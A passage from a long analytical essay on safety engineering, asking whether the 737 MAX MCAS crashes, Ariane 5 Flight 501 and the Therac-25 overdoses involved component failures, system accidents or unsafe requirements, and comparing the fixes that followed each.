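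In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers reproduced only the stabiliser movement that MCAS would have caused. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise these signs, immediately pull back and trim, and use the cutout switches if the movement continued. It made the same assumptions for all its models, in line with FAA guidance. In the real flights, the crews also faced a rattling control column and several airspeed and altitude alerts, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

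Boeing had some warning of the danger in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. He found the result catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

Suppose that unwanted MCAS activations happen as often as the major class allows, and that each one destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds correctly. To stay within the catastrophic limit, crews could then respond incorrectly at most once in 10,000 activations, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. The NTSB describes three flights on which a false sensor reading set off MCAS, and only one crew recovered. Investigators studied these flights because of the crashes, so they are not a fair sample, but they give no reason to believe that crews would fail so rarely.

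In the mailing-list discussion where Ladkin commented, one reply to Daniels questioned the Level C classification. The writer argued that MCAS could count as Level C only because pilots would step in, which turned out to be "rather a fragile operation". The writer knew of no rule requiring a manufacturer to update the safety analysis with what it learned about pilots' responses.

### Enough for what?

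Whether the sensor was a single point of failure depends on which outcome counts as dangerous. A false reading from one sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down when the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, which are routine conditions. It was not enough by itself to destroy the aircraft, because the first Lion Air crew had the same false reading and landed safely. A defender of Boeing's design could say that the pilots were the second line of defence.

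That argument works only if the sensor's failure does not also weaken the crew's ability to respond, but here it did. Other systems also used the angle-of-attack readings to calculate airspeed and altitude and to warn of a stall, so the sensor that set off MCAS also gave the pilots several false alarms. On the Ethiopian flight, even the autopilot briefly lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that a computer had calculated from the false angle. The same failure caused the emergency and made it harder to recognise. My multiplication of 10⁻⁵ by the crew's error rate therefore understates the risk if that rate comes from calm simulator tests, because crews err more often when the sensor has failed.

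It makes sense to treat the unwanted nose-down push as the dangerous outcome, as the FAA did when it put the use of a single sensor first on its list of problems. By that measure, the left sensor was a single point of failure. Neither inertial unit on Ariane 5 was, because the rocket would have survived if only one had shut down.

### Did the software meet its requirements?

Daniels's claim was about the software alone. He said that no airliner in passenger service had ever been lost because software implemented its requirements incorrectly, but that several fatal accidents had happened because software correctly implemented unsafe requirements. He counted the 737 MAX among these, along with an Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993.

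The recorded data support him on MCAS. The NTSB describes both the stabiliser's nine-second movements and the five-second pauses as part of the program's design, so neither was a malfunction. The Ethiopian recorder had no channel showing when MCAS was active, so the investigators recognised it by its typical behaviour, such as the rate at which the stabiliser moved and the five-second delay after a pilot stopped trimming. They could do this only because the program followed its rules.

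The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure seem to disagree with Daniels. They titled one part of their final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". This contradicts Daniels only if he and the staff mean the same requirements. A program may follow every rule about when to move the stabiliser and by how much, and still fail to meet a broader requirement about how the aircraft should handle. The Mars Polar Lander's software raised the same difficulty.

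Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, examined the hypothesis that flaws in software engineering played a critical role. As outsiders relying on public statements, they described four possible process flaws. Their hypothesis is compatible with Daniels's view, since a poor process can produce unsafe requirements that programmers then implement perfectly.

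People who call the crashes a component failure usually mean the sensor. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* refers to a "broken" sensor and to design and certification mistakes that "set the stage for the disaster". Daniels would hardly object, since his article with Hampton begins by blaming "failures in design, maintenance, operation and the regulation of aircraft". His "unsafe requirement" is largely the same flaw that others call a "single point of failure", which is that Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser repeatedly on the readings of one sensor. The first term directs an investigator to the people who wrote the requirements, and the second to the sensor and the missing comparison with the second sensor.

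### The warning that did not work

The previous 737 model had a standard alert, AOA DISAGREE, that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing meant the alert to be standard on the 737 MAX too, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the display.

Hampton and Daniels explain that the software supplier accidentally introduced this dependence while fixing a related problem, and that Boeing's tests did not catch it. The alert was missing on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, and Boeing did not say so publicly until after the first crash.

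The AOA Disagree alert is the clearest case in the two crashes of software that did not do what Boeing wanted. It refutes the claim that all the software on these aircraft met its requirements. It doesn't refute Daniels, because he was writing about MCAS and the alert is part of the display software.

The importance of the missing alert is harder to judge. It would not have stopped MCAS. On the Ethiopian flight it would have been one of many messages on an aircraft already in trouble. It might have made more difference at Lion Air, because it would probably have appeared on the flight before the accident. That flight's captain could have reported it along with his other warnings, and the engineers would have had a direct reason to check the sensor.

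### Sensor, shop, software and warning

It helps to put the three questions to each part separately, and to treat the two sensors as different cases.

| Part | Physical part stopped working as built? | Departed from written specification? | Departed from what it was meant to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air sensor | No, it left the repair shop with the error | Yes, almost certainly | Yes |
| Ethiopian sensor | Yes, on the American and French account | Yes, almost certainly | Yes |
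| Repair shop | Does not apply | Unclear | Yes |
| MCAS software | No | Apparently not in its detailed rules | Yes |
| AOA DISAGREE alert | No | Yes, it was meant to be standard | Yes |

The Lion Air sensor probably wasn't broken, although people often describe both crashes as the result of a broken sensor. It measured the angle steadily but read about 21 degrees too high. By the definition in *Software Never Fails*, it had not failed, because it already had the error when it arrived. Few others would accept this, since no one would buy an angle-of-attack sensor that is wrong by 21 degrees. Under IEC 61508, its failure was systematic, because it came from a repair that could produce the same error again.

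The FAA's remedy for the repair fits that description, because it changed a procedure. The sensor repair manual now requires a final independent check that the repair has not introduced a bias. This suggests that the old manual had no such check, so the shop may have followed its written instructions even though it failed in its job of returning a working sensor.

The maintenance staff who installed the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft are a separate component. They were supposed to test it after installation. The Indonesian investigators verified that the test in Boeing's manual would reveal a miscalibrated sensor, but they could not establish that anyone had carried it out properly. If the sensor was already miscalibrated when they installed it, somebody probably skipped the test or did it wrongly. Either would depart from a written procedure, and so be a failure even on the narrowest reading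 of Leveson's definition.

Whether MCAS failed depends on the difficult question of what it was meant to do. Boeing intended it to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, but on these flights it did so when a sensor wrongly reported a high angle. Boeing's hazard assessment listed unintended MCAS activation as a hazard, much as AECL's fault tree had listed the computer selecting the wrong energy. By the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, MCAS therefore failed. The false reading was an external fault, and the decision to rely on a single sensor was an internal design fault.

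Under the definitions in Leveson's 2004 slides, MCAS's behavior would count as a fault rather than a failure, like that of her relay that closes at the wrong moment. MCAS acted on bad sensor data, whereas AECL's Therac-25 program had no bad input in the three overdoses that investigators explained, and Ariane 5's inertial units received accurate measurements of a real flight. Of the three programs, MCAS has the best claim to have followed its instructions, and its crashes are also the accidents in which the hardware most clearly went wrong. In Leveson's terms, the sensors alone make both crashes component failure accidents, however one classifies MCAS.

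## System accident, and how the verdict depends on where the parts are drawn

Leveson borrowed the term "system accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, but his system accidents involve several failures, while hers, on her strictest definition, involve none. Anyone who applies the term to the Therac-25, Ariane 5 or the 737 MAX therefore needs to say which definition they mean. Under either definition, whether an accident qualifies also depends on what counts as a part.

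### Several failures at once

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their water. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the valve looked closed to the operators. *Book Review*, which summarises Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* for a university course, places all four failures within the first thirteen seconds.

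In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow says that three of the four failures had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they misled the operators, who followed their training and made things worse, and over half of the core melted.

He blames two properties of the plant. It was interactively complex, meaning its parts could affect one another in ways that were hard to foresee and notice. It was also tightly coupled, meaning a change in one part caused changes in others before anyone had time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts affect one another. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. Systems with both properties are prone to system accidents, which Perrow also calls "normal accidents" because he thinks such systems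 will have them sooner or later, however rarely.

Perrow sorts accidents by how the failures combine. In a component failure accident, one or more failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence". A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both kinds start with something that fails, so his theory does not support the claim that nothing failed. His list of what can fail is also broad, including equipment, designs, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment.

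Few accidents meet the definition. In the early 1980s, US nuclear plants filed about 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents, meaning damage to a whole subsystem or more, and that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. He writes that in the purest system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong". He does not count the Challenger space shuttle, the gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case people had made large mistakes and could clearly have avoided the disaster.

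### Perrow's critics

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, thinks the category of system accidents is too small to be of much use. Perrow would hardly dispute its size, since he says himself that such accidents are rare. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins also complains that Perrow's concepts are so loosely defined that nobody can be sure which accidents they cover. His more damaging objection, in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), is that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and that management failures readily explain it. If he is right, the theory does not apply to the accident it was built on.

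The theory is also hard to refute. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points to one reason: a long record without a normal accident never shows that none will happen.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. They object to the way he sorts whole industries by these properties, because engineers decide how complex and tightly coupled each design will be. They say air traffic control is safe because its designers split the airspace into sectors that hardly affect one another.

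Leveson and colleagues also compare Perrow's classification with accident records. He puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Manufacturing and mining sit lower on his chart, but refineries, chemical plants and mines have had many accidents. This comparison is not quite fair, because Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems, and he never said that mines were safe. He said that mine accidents are mostly component failure accidents, and a count of all accidents can't test that. A better criticism is that Perrow may have judged some systems to be complex partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. He concedes this in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote.

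Perrow distrusts added safety devices because they make a complex system more complex. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply that redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Designers can also remove a hazard, separate the parts or add interlocks. They do not have to foresee every sequence of events, since lifeboats help passengers whatever sank the ship. Dulac, Marais and Leveson admit that Perrow's own theory suggests simpler, more loosely coupled designs, which his encyclopedia entry recommends.

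The most relevant objection from Leveson and colleagues is to Perrow's definitions. They write that he "seems to assume that accidents require failures" and offer the Mars Polar Lander as a counterexample.

### Leveson's two versions

Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a system accident as one that arises in the interactions among components "rather than in the failure of individual components". Perrow had not drawn this contrast. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* is stricter still and refers to dysfunctional interactions "between non-failed components".

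The strict version doesn't cover accidents that involve both a failure and an unsafe interaction, such as the F-18 crash in which a mechanical failure caused data to reach the software too fast. Leveson's own theory of accidents, STAMP, does cover them, because it treats an accident as a loss of control over how the parts of a system behave together, whatever caused the loss. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* list component failures among the causes that STAMP covers, along with unsafe interactions and flawed requirements. The online essay *System safety* (2018) quotes a line from her book to the same effect. This suggests a looser meaning, in which a system accident is any accident where the parts interacted unsafely, whether or not one of them had failed.

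In the 2004 paper, Leveson applies the strict version to Ariane 5, without the "in most cases" that had qualified her statement about spacecraft. She calls the loss a system accident and says the components "operated exactly the way the designers had planned".

### The three accidents under each meaning

*Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a survey of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reduces Perrow's distinction to the number of failures and the degree of surprise. The two are connected because an analyst can consider what happens if each component fails, but combinations of failures soon become too numerous to check. A system with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures and about 166 million combinations of three.

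In the 737 MAX crashes, a single false sensor reading was enough to set off MCAS. An analyst going through the components one by one would have come to that sensor without searching through combinations of them. Under Boeing's hazard classification, nobody had to do this analysis.

Boeing did not anticipate the sequence, because no one there had followed a false reading through to its effects on the crew. But Perrow's encyclopedia entry describes failures that interact in ways designers *could not* anticipate, and that is the better test. If overlooking a sequence were enough, a manufacturer could turn its component failure accidents into system accidents by doing less analysis. By Perrow's test, a foreseeable chain of events from one bad sensor is a component failure accident. The Ethiopian crash is the clearer case, since it came after the Lion Air crash had shown what a false reading could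 do. SINTEF similarly does not count a train collision at Åsta in Norway as a normal accident. Several parts of the railway organisation were involved, but a similar collision had happened in 1975 and people had warned of another.

Perrow excluded Challenger from system accidents because people had made large, avoidable mistakes, and he would presumably exclude the MAX crashes for the same reason. There is still a case for including them. *Book Review* quotes his description of events that are "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", which fits what the pilots went through. Several things also went wrong before the Lion Air crash, including the repair, the test after installation and the AOA DISAGREE alert.

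Flight 501 fits Perrow's definition better. Its inertial reference units stopped within a twentieth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up little more than two seconds later, so the system was tightly coupled. Perrow also treats faults in designs and procedures as failures, so the unprotected conversion, the leftover alignment function and the shutdown rule can be counted as several failures that did harm only in combination. Again, the accident may not qualify because it may have been foreseeable. The inquiry board thought the missing trajectory test would have exposed the problem.

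At Tyler, the operator could not tell what "Malfunction 54" meant, and the program's tasks interacted in ways that no one could see from the console. However, one missed edit was enough to cause the overdose, and AECL had already listed the wrong energy in its fault tree as an event to avoid. None of the three accidents is clearly a system accident in Perrow's sense.

In Leveson's strict sense, the 737 MAX crashes were not system accidents because sensors failed, and the Therac-25 overdoses were not because the software had coding errors. Ariane 5 qualifies only if its parts are judged solely by their written requirements. In the looser sense, all three qualify. In the Therac-25, for example, a beam that didn't match the turntable's position was clearly an unsafe interaction. But it's hard to think of a serious accident in a complicated machine that wouldn't qualify, so the looser sense does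 little to distinguish accidents.

### The argument from levels

Suppose everyone agreed on what failure is, and said that a part fails when it departs from what it was meant to do. People could still disagree about whether a component had failed, because they could disagree about what the components are. A sceptic might put it like this:

1. Engineers can divide any system more finely or more coarsely, and nothing in the machine makes one division the right one.
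2. A flaw in the design of the whole, at one level, is a failed part at the next level down.
3. So an accident with no failed component under one division has a failed component under another.
4. "No component failed" therefore describes the analyst's division and not the accident.

The first premise matches how engineers and sociologists work. Perrow uses four levels, in which a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit, a cooling system is a subsystem, and the plant is the system. He also places people at different levels, counting a miner as a part and a pilot as a subsystem. *What is System Safety?* describes how an analyst drawing a fault tree works down through such levels until only the simplest malfunctions are left.

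*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short commentary published by the same research group in Bielefeld, supports the second premise. It notes in passing that the interface through which parts interact "can itself properly be considered a `part' of the system". The interface between the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors and its software was meant to report a touchdown, but it reported one when the legs opened. If that interface counts as a part, Leveson's first example of an accident without component failure had a failed component.

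The sceptic's argument about an investigator's choice of parts is similar to one Leveson accepts about the choice of causes. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali in Colombia typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, from the crew's haste to the lack of an international standard for navigation data. Each fully explains it, and in her view we may learn more about the investigator than about the accident from which one the investigator chooses.

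The second premise is false as it stands, though, because a failure can disappear when a system is divided into smaller parts. When the Therac-25's Class3 counter rolled over, the instruction that added 1 to 255 and produced 0 did what the computer's makers meant it to do with a single byte. So one of the program's routines failed even though none of its instructions did.

If we draw the parts large enough, we always find one that failed, because nobody builds a machine to have accidents. If the whole rocket counts as a component of the launch programme, for example, then a component failed. This makes the third step of the argument true, but only in a way that nobody would deny. The argument still shows that "no component failed" is an incomplete statement until someone says which components.

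### Divisions that engineers fix in advance

Someone defending the phrase "no component failed" can answer that the system is usually divided into components before the accident, when a company specifies a part, orders it from a supplier and accepts delivery. Ariane's inertial units, for example, came from a supplier and had their own specification, so no analyst drew that boundary afterwards. The phrase can then mean that every supplier delivered what its customer had asked for, which is a factual claim that may be false.

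This works fairly well for Ariane 5, but the boundary depends on how the project divided the work. Had one company built the whole rocket, there might have been no separate specification for the unit, and the flight would have ended the same way. Contracts are also nested. The partners who agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification worked at several contractual levels. Somebody near the top had presumably promised a rocket that flies and did not deliver one, even though the supplier met its specification. This approach doesn't help with the Therac-25, because AECL wrote the software itself and documented hardly any of it.

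A second answer is that the verdict is relative but can still be right or wrong. Whether a town lies to the north depends on where you start, but once you have said where, you can be wrong about it. Likewise, once someone has named the parts and the standard, whether a part failed is a matter of fact. A person who counts sensors as components and says that none failed on the Ethiopian flight is mistaken, whichever investigators are right about the bird strike.

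Leveson has a further reply, which seems to me the best of the three, though she does not address the sceptic directly. She holds that safety exists only at the level of the whole, just as an apple's shape is not a property of its cells. An engineer can test how reliable a valve is by examining the valve, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it. The same is true of an interface, such as the link between the lander's legs and its software. Even if the sceptic calls that link a component, someone still has to examine the sensors and the program together, because the link is wrong only in view of what the sensors do and what the program does with their signal.

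### A subroutine, a repair shop and a safety team

These replies can be tried on three things that people do not usually have in mind when they talk about components.

Dividing Ariane's inertial unit into subroutines locates the exception more exactly, in the routine that converted the horizontal bias. It does not uncover a broken requirement, because the partners had decided to leave that conversion unprotected. The mistake was in their decision rather than in the code. In the Therac-25, the machine, its program and the routine that used Class3 all failed, so the verdict is the same down to the level of single instructions.

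Counting the repair shop as a component changes the analysis of the Lion Air crash but not the Ethiopian one. The Lion Air sensor still failed, but that failure can now be traced to the shop, whose job was to return a working sensor. Whether the shop itself failed depends on which obligations count. It may have met the requirements of its repair manual, but it did not meet the expectations of an airline paying for a refurbished sensor. If the manual was at fault, the failure could be traced further, to the people who wrote it and then to whoever approved it. Leveson's point about causes applies here too, since the facts of the accident don't determine where to stop.

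Safety assessment teams are the hardest case for the claim that no component failed. Each project had people whose job was to identify dangers in advance. AECL's analysts drew the fault tree, the Ariane partners reviewed the seven conversions, and Boeing's engineers classified the hazard of an unwanted MCAS activation. All of them got something important wrong. If such a team is a component, and a component fails when it doesn't achieve its purpose, then a component failed in all three accidents. One also failed in the British chemical reactor accident, assuming it was somebody's job to tell the programmers which valve had to open first.

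That verdict is too easy to reach if the team's purpose is to prevent every accident, because any accident then proves that the team failed. "Some component always fails" would be true by definition, just as "software never fails" was in Entropic Thoughts. A fairer test is what a competent team could have done at the time. The three teams still fall short, because each omitted something it could have done without hindsight. AECL's analysts left programming errors out of their analysis, the Ariane partners seem not to have checked the horizontal bias against trajectory data, and Boeing never simulated a false sensor reading.

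The fairer standard also allows for accidents in which no team failed. Leveson and colleagues describe the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, following an analysis by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their choices might interact. Each decision may have been right within its own limits. If it was nobody's job to look at the combination, the sceptic can't point to a part that failed, only to one that should have existed. Leveson's claim is strongest for accidents of this sort, but Therac-25, Ariane 5 and MCAS are not among them, because in each case somebody did have that job.

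The table shows whether a component failed in each accident, with the parts drawn at several levels. A verdict that stays the same across levels, like the one on the Therac-25's software, depends little on the analyst. The verdict on Ariane 5 is less stable because it changes with both the part examined and the standard applied.

| Accident | Component | Level | Physical part stopped working as built? | Departed from written specification? | Departed from what it was meant to do? |
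|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Hamilton | Turntable switch | Physical part | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Therac-25, Tyler | Audio monitor | Physical part | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Therac-25, Tyler and second Yakima | Control software | Program | No | Hardly anything written to depart from | Yes |
| Therac-25, second Yakima | Set-up routine with Class3 | Routine | No | Hardly anything written to depart from | Yes |
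| Therac-25, all | AECL's safety analysts | Team | Does not apply | Unclear | Yes |
| Ariane 5 | Inertial reference units | Equipment with its software | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Ariane 5 | Conversion of the horizontal bias | Routine | No | Apparently not | Disputable, as nobody needed the result after lift-off |
| Ariane 5 | Partners who reviewed the conversions | Team | Does not apply | Unclear | Yes |
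| 737 MAX, Lion Air | Left angle-of-attack sensor | Physical part | No, it left the repair shop with the error | Yes, almost certainly | Yes |
| 737 MAX, Lion Air | Repair shop | Organisation | Does not apply | Unclear | Yes |
| 737 MAX, Ethiopian | Left angle-of-attack sensor | Physical part | Yes, on the American and French account | Yes, almost certainly | Yes |
| 737 MAX, both | MCAS | Program | No | Apparently not in its detailed rules | Yes |
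| 737 MAX, both | AOA DISAGREE alert | Program | No | Yes | Yes |
| 737 MAX, both | Boeing's hazard assessors | Team | Does not apply | Unclear | Yes |

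## What each label would have engineers fix

When engineers name the cause of an accident, they are usually also deciding what to change. If a coding error caused the Therac-25 overdoses, the obvious remedy is to correct the code. If a specification error caused the Flight 501 failure, it is to rewrite the specification, and if the 737 MAX had a single point of failure, it is to make MCAS use the second sensor. After each accident, the manufacturer or an official body drew up a list of changes that can be compared with these labels.

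### The first repairs

AECL and the FAA both began by correcting one component, and in both cases another accident followed.

AECL twice responded to overdoses by changing a part. After the Hamilton overdose, it reworked the turntable switches, but the machines overdosed four more patients. Four days after the second overdose at Tyler, it sent every clinic a letter, which Leveson and Turner reprint, with instructions to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and insulate the contacts underneath. Operators who mistyped would have to reset the machine and reenter the whole prescription, so they could no longer make the quick correction that had triggered the fault. The FDA complained that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. Nine months later, the Class3 counter rolled over at Yakima and caused another overdose. This was a different software fault, so disabling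 the key did not prevent it.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA changed its requirements for crews, ordering pilots to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

Both repairs addressed real problems. Without the cursor key, operators could not repeat the edit that had killed two men, and the cutout switches stopped MCAS. But the edit triggered only one of the defects in the Therac-25's software, and the switches helped only if pilots used them promptly and correctly amid several false alarms.

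### The final lists

The later changes went much further. Some were repairs, which make a part do what its designers intended. Some corrected a requirement, giving a part a better rule to follow. Others added a barrier, such as an interlock, which blocks a dangerous state without relying on the part that might cause it.

AECL's first plan, in June 1986, had six items, four of which changed how the software behaved. The FDA repeatedly sent the plan back. After the overdose at Yakima in January 1987, the agency asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. Eight days later, the director of its radiological products division wrote that the FDA could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The fifth and final revision, in July 1987, included several barriers. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found nothing wrong in the parts that controlled beam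 scanning and energy selection, but they were too complicated to inspire much confidence, so AECL decided to protect those two functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board made 14 recommendations, and none singles out the conversion that overflowed. The first is to switch off the alignment function at lift-off and to run no unneeded software in flight. Others are to change the rule that shut the units down and to add the trajectory to the specifications. Most of the rest concern how people look for mistakes, including complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and reviews in which outsiders judge the arguments instead of checking that forms are filled in.

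Boeing at first focused on when MCAS should activate and reset. The FAA then examined the trim system more broadly, in a review that lasted more than 22 months and took over 60,000 hours of staff time. It identified seven safety issues and a remedy for each.

The table sorts the main changes and gives a judgment on whether each would have prevented the accident by itself.

| Accident | Change | Kind | Enough alone? |
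|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Correct the code that missed edits | Repair | At Tyler, but not at Yakima |
| Therac-25 | Give Class3 a fixed value | Repair | At Yakima in 1987, but not at Tyler |
| Therac-25 | End the treatment after a dose fault instead of pausing it | Requirement | No, but it would have prevented second bursts |
| Therac-25 | Circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse | Barrier | Probably at Tyler, doubtful at Yakima |
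| Therac-25 | Interlock between the bending magnet and the X-ray equipment | Barrier | Probably at both |
| Ariane 5 | Switch off alignment at lift-off | Requirement | Yes |
| Ariane 5 | Never let a sensor stop sending its best data | Requirement | Probably |
| Ariane 5 | Include the trajectory in specifications and tests | Requirement | Probably |
| Ariane 5 | Confine an exception to the task that caused it | Barrier | Probably |
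| 737 MAX | Use both sensors for MCAS | Requirement | Yes |
| 737 MAX | Allow one activation for each high-angle event | Requirement | Probably |
| 737 MAX | Limit how far MCAS can move the stabiliser | Requirement | Probably |
| 737 MAX | Monitor that compares the two flight control computers | Barrier | Unclear, as it is meant for a faulty computer |
| 737 MAX | Make the AOA DISAGREE alert work on every aircraft | Repair | No |
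| 737 MAX | Add a final check to the sensor repair manual | Requirement | Probably for Lion Air, but not for Ethiopian |

The sorting is rough. For example, having MCAS use both sensors corrects a requirement, but it also protects the aircraft from a false reading on one side, much as a barrier would.

### Which changes would have been enough

The judgment about comparing the two sensors is the most certain. Their readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by about 50 or more on the Ethiopian one, so a program that compared them could reasonably have been designed not to push the nose down. The judgment about limiting MCAS to one activation is less certain. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain had corrected only a little of the first movement when the second began. Without the second, he would have had time to keep correcting with the electric trim, but he would still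 have had to deal with the false alarms.

The circuit that stopped the Therac-25's beam after one excessive pulse is harder to judge. The existing protection needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, so at Tyler the circuit would have limited the dose to a single pulse. An AECL manager thought the changes planned after Tyler would have worked at Yakima too. But although the circuit was independent of the software, it relied on signals from the ion chambers. Leveson and Turner note that no ion chamber is in place when the turntable is in the field-light position, as it was at Yakima, so the circuit may have had nothing to measure there.

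The magnet interlock was meant to keep the beam off in X-ray mode unless the target and filter were in place. At both Tyler and Yakima, the machine had X-ray settings, but neither part was in the beam. The interlock would have blocked both overdoses, provided it checked the magnet itself and not the mode shown on the operator's screen.

People had asked AECL for barriers before anyone knew about the defects. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check of the turntable's position in September 1985. Canadian regulators asked for one that November, and the clinic's lawyer asked in January 1986. AECL did not add one until after the last overdose. The clinic in Vancouver had fitted its own interlock to check the current from the electron gun, but AECL called the interlock redundant. The men at Tyler received an electron beam at the current meant for X-rays, so a similar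 interlock might well have saved them.

For Ariane 5, protecting the conversion would have saved Flight 501, and so would several other corrections, but they differ in what else they would prevent. Protecting the conversion would fix one of the three variables that the partners had left unprotected. Switching off alignment would remove every danger from that function after lift-off. Only changing the rules about exceptions would help if something went wrong in a function that the rocket needs in flight.

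A rule that suits one machine can be dangerous in another. The Ariane 5 inquiry board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, because the rocket could not fly without attitude information. On the 737 MAX, a sensor kept sending false data and MCAS acted on it. The aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the safe response to doubtful data is for MCAS to do nothing.

### Would more reliable parts have helped?

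Leveson argues that engineers cannot make a system safe by making its parts more reliable. Flight 501 supports her argument. The hardware in both inertial units was working, and more durable units would have shut down at the same moment.

NASA takes this problem seriously because its spacecraft usually have it too. According to a NASA bulletin, even designs with several redundant computers normally run the same flight program on each one. The agency requires crewed spacecraft to survive at least one software error without using their emergency systems. Training slides from NASA (2022) list the usual ways to do this, such as different back-up software, manual control, a reduced "safe mode", uploading a new program, or restarting the computer. Most of these would have been useless on Flight 501, which had no crew and broke up little more than two seconds after the units stopped. A simpler program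 that was already running and calculated only attitude and velocity might have worked.

Writing the back-up program separately helps less than one might expect. Researchers who had several programs written from one specification found that the programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

The 737 MAX is evidence against Leveson's claim. If the left sensor had been accurate on both flights, neither aircraft would have crashed. Comparing two sensors is a standard remedy for unreliable hardware, and it works here because a bad repair or a bird strike usually affects only one side. Leveson could correctly reply that the second sensor was already on the aircraft and only a requirement to use it was missing, but the new requirement is meant to protect the aircraft from a component failure.

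The Therac-25 partly supports her view. A more reliable component would have helped, since correct code would have saved the three patients whose overdoses investigators could explain. But the FDA could not tell when the code was correct. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients from the same bug without anyone having to find it. Interlocks are components too and can fail, as AECL thought the Hamilton switches had, but engineers can test a circuit with one simple job far more thoroughly than a program with many tasks.

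### How often requirements are to blame

Daniels and others who say that MCAS met its requirements rely on Leveson's more general claim that software accidents come from bad requirements and hardly ever from bad code. Her wording has become stronger. In 1986, in a passage quoted in Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, she attributed "most" accidents involving software to errors in the requirements. She and Turner also wrote "most" in 1993, when they described the Therac-25 as an exception. In a 2020 column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote "virtually all accidents involving software".

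The best data come from Lutz's study of Voyager and Galileo, but they support the claim less directly than people who make it suggest. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog summary of her paper, 209 of the 387 errors could have had serious or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Lutz classified each of the 209 by what was wrong in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the flaw in the project's methods that made the mistake likely.

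At the first step, the largest group of safety-related errors, 52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo, came from programs that performed a required function incorrectly. By Leveson's own definition, those programs would have failed, because they departed from their requirements. The trouble turned out to lie in the requirements only at the later steps, which showed that developers had misunderstood them or nobody had identified them. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from misunderstood requirements.

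Lutz's figures support the claim that the trouble began with the requirements, but not the claim that the software met them. An imprecise requirement can lead a programmer to write code that departs from it.

Testers caught all the errors in Lutz's sample, which probably supports Leveson's view. Testing a program against its requirements catches departures from them better than it catches bad requirements, so bad requirements should make up a larger share of the errors that survive testing and cause accidents than they did of Lutz's sample. But this assumes that the project has written requirements and tests against them thoroughly. AECL did neither, so it isn't surprising that its coding errors reached patients.

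In 1993, three years before Flight 501, Lutz also recommended that projects write requirements for "defensive design", such as checks on input, protection against overflow and limits for saturated signals. The advice applies to the Therac-25's one-byte counter and saturated ion chambers, the horizontal bias on Ariane 5, and MCAS, which accepted an angle-of-attack reading of 74.5 degrees just after take-off. Such requirements can also change how a defect is labelled. If the Ariane partners had adopted a general rule that every conversion must be safe from overflow, the same unprotected line would have been a coding error.

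### From 8 per cent to over 90

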